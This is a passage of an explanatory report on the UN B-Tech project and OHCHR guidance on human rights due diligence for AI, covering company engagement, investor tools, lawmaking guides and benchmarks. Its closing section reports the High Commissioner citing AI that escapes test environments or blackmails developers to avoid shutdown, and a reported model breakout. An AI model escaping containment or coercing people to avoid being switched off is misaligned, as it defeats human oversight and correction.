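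Most of this extends the 2022 report to AI, but the attention to labour is more distinctive. OHCHR discussed the fragmentation of labour markets and the often exploitative conditions of the people who prepare data for AI systems. These workers are easy to overlook in an assessment that starts with a finished product and covers only its users.

At the same session, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, presented a report on a similar subject. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) examined governments and businesses that buy or use AI but do not develop it. The panel received more than 75 written submissions. It found that many businesses were only beginning to understand how AI could affect human rights, despite more than 1,000 AI-related standards worldwide. It also criticised the European Union's AI Act for allowing companies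 to export systems that the Act bans within the Union. The report dealt mainly with AI built for specific tasks, so it complements B-Tech's work on foundation models.

In June 2026 OHCHR reported to the Council's 62nd session on the due diligence that states themselves should carry out. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes recommendations for public registers of government AI systems, independent audits and a right to human review of decisions made with AI. Under these recommendations, a state that cannot effectively reduce a system's risk should not deploy it, or should prohibit that use. OHCHR's high-risk areas include military AI, which received no such attention in the taxonomy. OHCHR also addressed harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time, which one person's complaint may not reveal.

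### From foundation models to products

B-Tech has since focused more on the people who design products. On 8 July 2026 OHCHR and BSR launched a programme in Geneva on AI products that companies build by customising or fine-tuning (further training) foundation models. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), it aims to produce due diligence tools for product teams and to help civil society take part while products are still being designed. The main output will be a practical guide to due diligence on individual products, which was not finished as of December 2026. OHCHR and BSR plan to release it in early 2027, along with short briefs and further consultations.

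Participants at the launch wanted the guide to build on the Guiding Principles instead of inventing another process. They also asked companies to write human rights requirements into the technical specifications that engineers already use. This is sensible because engineers test a product against its specification and may never read the human rights policy. For example, a requirement that the product never reveal one customer's address to another is easier to test before release than an instruction to "respect privacy".

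At a panel on product development that day, Pria Chetty, executive director of the research organisation Research ICT Africa, said that companies design most AI products for African, Asian and Latin American markets outside those regions, without allowing for local laws, data or working conditions. In the organisation's *Human Rights at the drawing board*, she warned that a product can comply fully where it was designed and "still fail the community that receives it". A design-stage assessment could make this worse if the team treats the assessment as finished once the product ships.

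Participants at a separate B-Tech session that day observed that Asian start-ups often depend on large technology companies for models, computing power and data, and lack the resources for thorough due diligence. They encouraged the large companies to share testing tools and expertise. Without such help, a start-up may have to trust a supplier's assurances about a model it cannot examine. Only 17 of the 180 people at the day's events came from industry, compared with 70 from civil society, so the guide will need to reach many more of its intended users elsewhere.

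### Measuring the risk

A product team also needs to know how often its model causes harm and whether a change has reduced it. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, October 2025) proposes a way to measure this using the Guiding Principles. The evaluator chooses a specific use of a model, identifies the tasks in which its output could affect people's rights, and designs a metric for each risk. The share of harmful outputs indicates how likely harm is. A score, for instance from 0 to 1, can rate how bad an output is, and a comparison between social groups shows who bears the harm.

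The evaluator then interprets the results for each right. The evaluator considers whether someone could correct the harm only at this stage, because that depends on the organisation using the model. A newspaper's editors, for example, may catch an error before publication. How often the model performs the task also matters. A model that makes a harmful error in 1% of 100,000 articles produces 1,000 bad articles, compared with 50 for a model that errs in 10% of 500.

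Raman and colleagues used the method to test five publicly available models on political journalism. They asked the models to write about Donald Trump's false claim, in a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A model could damage access to information by repeating the claim without correction, by leaving it out or playing it down, or by denying it without evidence. The researchers also varied the editorial stance and story angle to see whether models pushed readers towards one political view, which would threaten freedom of thought.

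This method is much closer to due diligence than a general safety score is, because it starts with a use and the people it could hurt. But one false claim in one country doesn't show how a model handles political news in general. The method also changes the meaning of scope, which under the Guiding Principles is the number of people affected. A comparison between groups mainly shows how unevenly a harm falls, so a harm that affects everyone equally could have a very wide scope and still not show up.

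*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether language models can reason about human rights law. Its benchmark, HumRightsBench, presents realistic scenarios in which a model must identify the problem, recall the relevant law, apply it and propose remedies. The pilot covered only the right to water. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 had overall accuracy scores from 34% to 58%. Scores on individual tasks ranged from 2.5% to 77%, and answers varied considerably when the researchers repeated the test. On questions with fixed answers, the models did worst at detecting violations of obligations.

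These results matter most to a company that wants to use AI for its human rights assessments, since finding violations is central to that work. They are little help in judging the harm a model does in other uses. A model could answer every question about water correctly and still produce the deepfakes in the example above. The test also needs refinement. Human rights lawyers and practitioners who checked the questions gave them average accuracy ratings of 63% to 91%, so some answers may have been marked wrong because the question was flawed.

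## Work with companies, investors and lawmakers, 2021 to 2026

B-Tech cannot make anyone follow its guidance, so it tries to persuade the people who can act on it: human rights staff at technology companies, the companies' shareholders, and the officials who draft laws.

### The Community of Practice

B-Tech's main channel to companies is the Community of Practice, a small group of company representatives who meet online to discuss how to apply the Guiding Principles. According to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021), the sessions are confidential, and B-Tech later publishes notes on the main themes without attributing cases to any company.

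Twelve companies took part in the Tech Company Community of Practice in 2021: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. According to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021), each company nominates two people, attends every core session, helps to share what the group learns, and brings its chief executive or another suitable executive to a yearly discussion with the High Commissioner. Two or three outside experts join each core session as "critical friends". None of the companies' commitments obliges them to assess a particular product, publish the result or change anything.

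OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the 2021 list. That means little in itself, since Anthropic was founded that year and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. There is no public confirmation that either company joined later. A UN Today article published after the generative AI project describes the members as "the biggest tech companies" without naming them.

B-Tech's Community of Practice began with three two-hour sessions in April and May 2021 on strategy and the role of senior leaders. Its members had a clear view of their priority risks, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on strategic aspects of business respect* (2021), and more of them were assessing specific technologies such as AI, 5G and face recognition. They also discussed which "significant business decisions" need a human rights analysis. These are decisions, usually made by top executives, that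 set or serve a company's strategic goals. B-Tech did not prescribe how boards should handle them because it saw no single model that would suit every company.

A second note, OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (2021), reveals more about the gaps. Many companies had well-rehearsed procedures for responding when a government changed its laws or policies in a way that threatened privacy or free expression. Work on their own products was less consistent. Some companies assessed parts of their range, and human rights staff were still trying to make human rights part of ordinary product development. B-Tech framed the remaining problems as questions for later sessions, asking whether boards act on due diligence findings, how companies can consult affected people better, who should do what when several companies supply parts of one service, and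 what a remedy for digital harm looks like. Because B-Tech framed the weaknesses this way and named no company, readers cannot tell which members had them.

B-Tech returned to the subject in November 2023 with an overview of company practice on human rights and responsible AI, one of its three generative AI papers. The findings on what companies were doing got little publicity, and the project's own announcement highlighted only recommendations. At a UN forum that week, Google's head of human rights, Alex Walden, said the company was training staff according to their jobs, circulating guidance on human rights standards and trying to carry out assessments fast enough to keep up with the technology, Sustainable Brands reported. Walden's account describes procedures and does not show that an assessment ever stopped or changed a product.

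Three smaller programmes reach people outside this group. A Peer Learning Platform offers public webinars to technology companies in different regions. A working group brings companies and civil society organisations together to give affected people more influence over product design. B-Tech Africa works with companies, investors and civil society on risks specific to the continent. BSR has also used B-Tech's generative AI work in a set of guides for companies' responsible AI staff, introduced in its *Overview of the Responsible AI Practitioner Guides*. This is a modest sign of uptake, because BSR had helped B-Tech with that work.

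### Questions for investors

In its 2020 paper on business models, OHCHR asked investors to use their influence over technology companies. On 10 March 2023, B-Tech launched the Institutional Investor Business Models Tool to help them do so. It combines questions for boards and executives with a simple framework for judging the answers. Investors, companies and civil society contributed to the questions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN B-Tech project launches Institutional Investor Business Model Tool* (2023). B-Tech designed the tool for investments in listed or private companies that are past their early growth. Regulators and campaigners can also use it, and companies can use it to assess themselves.

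The questions come on "engagement cards", each of which covers a single issue. Altiorem's *Human rights risks in tech* describes the cards, which help an investor to ask:

- whether the board and executives actively review the human rights risks of the business model;
- how the company manages those risks if its success depends on algorithms that make decisions about people;
- what it does about high-risk customers over whom it has little leverage;
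- what procedures it has for conflict zones and other high-risk areas;
- whether it uses "low-leverage" sales methods, which leave it little influence over the buyer, and how it limits the resulting harm.

An investor could use the last card to question the company in the earlier example, which sells software for searching recorded speech. The investor could ask how much of the software the company sells through resellers, and whether it can withhold updates from a ministry that jails journalists. Quoting the company's human rights policy would not answer these questions. A much better reply would describe a sale the company refused and say who made the decision. Even then, the investor usually has to rely on the company's own account.

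The tool does not cover start-ups, whose business models investors can influence most easily. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) describes a survey of the ten largest venture capital funds and the two largest start-up accelerators investing in generative AI. Hardly any of the twelve were taking steps to safeguard human rights.

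There are no published figures on how companies have answered B-Tech's questions, but there are figures for a similar campaign. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares large companies' social performance, set up a coalition on ethical AI in 2022. By November 2025 it included 64 investors with US$11.3 trillion in assets. They had approached 76 companies, of which 52 had responded in some way and 31 had agreed to a virtual meeting, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Microsoft was the only one of the world's five largest technology companies to engage actively. Apple, Alphabet and Meta had poor records, although Apple, Google (owned by Alphabet) and Facebook (now Meta) had joined B-Tech's Community of Practice in 2021. They may find a discussion among peers at the UN less demanding than questions from shareholders, who can vote against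 the board.

Some companies denied that the subject concerned them. One semiconductor firm told investors that its job was only to give AI developers efficient, fast and reliable chips. But under the Guiding Principles, a chip maker has to look for harm linked to its products through its customers.

Of the 44 companies that investors first approached in the campaign, 19 published their first AI principles within about a year and a half, and some said privately that the pressure had prompted or hastened the decision. It is hard to say how many would have published anyway, because the boom in generative AI and new legislation came in the same period. Microsoft is the clearest case of a company responding to shareholders. After they objected to its work for government agencies, it hired a law firm to assess its human rights impact and published the findings and recommendations.

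### The UNGPs Compass

For lawmakers, B-Tech developed the UNGPs Compass, a guide to checking whether a proposed law or incentive for technology companies fits the Guiding Principles. It outlined the plan at the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights (2022). *Fostering Business Respect for Human Rights in AI Governance and Beyond* (Ebert, 2024) developed the approach with comments from B-Tech's staff and from expert focus groups. CADE's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* summarises the resulting guide, which takes lawmakers through four stages.

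If a parliament is considering a law requiring foundation model developers to carry out human rights due diligence, the drafters first define the problem and the objective, using evidence and consulting the people affected. An objective such as "stopping image models from producing sexual images of real people" describes a harm that a developer can test for, while "making AI safe" would be too vague.

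Next, the drafters check data protection, cybercrime, company, labour and other existing laws for gaps, and ask whether those laws work in practice. They might find that the police can prosecute a person who posts such an image, but that no law requires the developer to test the model before releasing it.

The third stage is to choose a smart mix of measures. Parliament could require developers to carry out due diligence and publish a summary of it, and leave the technical details of filters to an industry standard. The measures should prioritize the most severe risks and reflect the developer's involvement in the harm, so liability could depend on whether the developer had tested the model and built sound filters.

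Finally, the drafters design oversight. A regulator could have the power to inspect test records, order an independent audit and impose fines, and victims would need somewhere to complain.

Working through these stages would expose some common defects, such as a duty that nobody enforces. But a government could complete all four and still pass a weak law, because the stages do not settle how much testing is enough or how large a fine should be. Companies are likely to lobby hardest on those points.

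### Due diligence by states

The Compass is about regulating companies. OHCHR's report of 18 June 2026 examined what states must do themselves, which OHCHR said had received much less attention. Besides the registers, audits and human review described earlier, the report covered how governments acquire AI. According to CADE, OHCHR found that AI often enters public administration through contracts with private companies, under procurement rules that may contain no binding human rights standards. OHCHR wants governments to require an independent impact assessment, write safeguards into the contract and keep monitoring the system once it is in use.

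Someone who loses benefits because of such a system may also struggle to find out why. *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, Centro Diritti Umani's summary of the report, lists a recommendation to remove legal barriers such as excessive claims of trade secrecy, which can stop a claimant from challenging a system in court.

OHCHR also went further on supervising companies. It wants authorities to have powers of investigation and enforcement in high-risk areas, and it expects states to regulate data brokers and infrastructure providers as well as AI developers and users. It can advise governments that ask for help, but its recommendations still depend on governments restraining their own police, border and military agencies.

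### What companies disclose

Two sets of comparisons give some idea of whether companies follow the Guiding Principles. Both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company can score badly because it publishes little, or score well on policies that its staff ignore.

Of the 200 large technology companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance examined, 71 had published AI principles by September 2024, up from 52 a year earlier. The number with a formal structure for governing AI, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 to 41. The share of published principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%, but the number rose from about 31 to about 38 because more companies had principles. Few companies explained how they put their principles into practice. Among the platform companies that investors approached, only Microsoft had released detailed findings from a human rights impact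 assessment. In a separate article, the Alliance warned that the publication of AI principles was slowing and called the momentum "fragile".

Some companies have done more thorough work. The German software company SAP puts every AI project through an ethics assessment and turns down those that fail. It has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. Nokia brings in a human rights expert when its screening flags a risk. Both accounts come from the alliance's selection of good practice, and neither includes the number of projects the company refused.

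Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that has compared technology companies for more than a decade, covers fewer companies in more depth. Its 2025 index rated 14 companies from the United States, China, South Korea and Russia, and 43 of their services, on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. For the third time, no company scored above 50%, although most had improved somewhat. Microsoft came first, although its score had not risen since 2022. X, formerly Twitter, had the steepest fall in the index's history. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Citing New Evidence of Backsliding by Tech Companies, Investors Reiterate Call* (2025) linked that fall to Elon Musk's takeover.

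The digital rights group Access Now wrote to all 14 companies with recommendations based on the index. By 20 October 2025, only Meta and Microsoft had replied. Microsoft said it would draw on its review of whether customers had used its products for mass surveillance in Gaza or the West Bank. It had published the findings and acted on them, which Access Now called a first for the sector. OHCHR had asked in 2020 for this kind of response to how customers use companies' products, but no evidence links Microsoft's decision to B-Tech.

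Neither comparison measures B-Tech's effect. Five of the twelve companies in the Community of Practice in 2021 were also in the 2025 index, including the one ranked first and the one with the record fall. Companies with capable human rights teams were probably more likely to join, so even a high average among members would be weak evidence that B-Tech helped. Twitter's case suggests that a human rights team's work can be fragile when the company's owner changes.

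### The dispute over voluntary engagement

Critics of voluntary engagement worry that taking part improves a company's reputation whether or not the company changes. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, has warned that companies could use due diligence as "yet another PR tool". It was criticising OECD guidance, but the objection applies at least as well to B-Tech. According to UN Today, the benefits B-Tech offers companies include a chance to "build goodwill" by publicising what they already do, and a voice in discussions of future regulation. A company can therefore gain a better reputation and access to policymakers by attending confidential meetings, from which the public learns only the general themes.

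B-Tech argues that companies need a "safe space" to discuss problems they haven't solved. This is plausible, because an employee who finds that a product helps police track dissidents is unlikely to discuss this in front of journalists, competitors' lawyers and potential claimants. Other companies may also have dealt with the same problem. B-Tech does not offer these meetings as a substitute for law. In its 2023 statement on generative AI, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), it called for mandatory and voluntary measures together.

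The need for candour justifies keeping the conversations private, but not the results. B-Tech could ask each member to report once a year on one product it had changed, or one customer it had refused, because of its due diligence. It could publish the answers without revealing who said what in a session. Companies with nothing to report would then gain less goodwill from belonging.

There is also some evidence that regulation changes companies' behaviour more than dialogue does. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights noted that Chinese companies, under pressure from regulators, had outpaced their peers on transparency in the 2025 index, while American companies had changed their due diligence little. Voluntary engagement had not increased transparency to the same extent, although greater transparency does not necessarily mean greater respect for rights, particularly where the state itself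 carries out surveillance.

### Türk's call for red lines

The High Commissioner went well beyond the language of B-Tech's guidance in *HRC63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. Türk (2026) shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called for countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, for independent verification, and for closer cooperation on security within the industry. He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, as "too powerful". OpenAI had already confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

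A week later Türk sent an open letter to countries and AI developers. He welcomed a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow development enough to put safeguards in place, but wrote that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he asked the countries that host frontier companies to make them report serious incidents, to verify what their systems can do and to require human rights due diligence. He also urged China and the United States to align their rules so that competition does not weaken those rules. Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) reports that in November he returned to the question of who holds power over AI and said the technology was being run in a "medieval" way.

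Much of this fits within the Guiding Principles. States can include both mandatory due diligence and a duty to report incidents in a smart mix of measures. Even the attention to extinction follows from the priority the principles give to severity. A developer would have to put a catastrophe that killed everyone near the top of its list even if it thought one unlikely.

Independent verification is a larger step. The commentary on Principle 21 mentions that it can make a company's human rights reporting more credible. Türk wants governments to verify the capabilities of the AI itself, whether or not the company has reported on them.

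The red lines go furthest because they would take away a choice that the Guiding Principles leave to every company. Under the Principles, a company investigates its own risks and decides how to respond, and no product is off limits in advance. OHCHR had come close to proposing red lines in June, when it advised states to prohibit uses of AI whose risks they could not reduce, and the European Union already bans some uses, such as social scoring. Türk's examples concern what an AI system is able to do rather than how people use it. A regulator would have to establish those abilities before anyone was hurt, because remedy would come too late for the worst of these risks.

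In the speech, Türk did not say exactly where the lines should be or who would verify that companies kept to them. More than 200 prominent people had asked governments in September 2025 to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. Governments had reached no such agreement when he spoke, and the Human Rights Council has no power to impose one.
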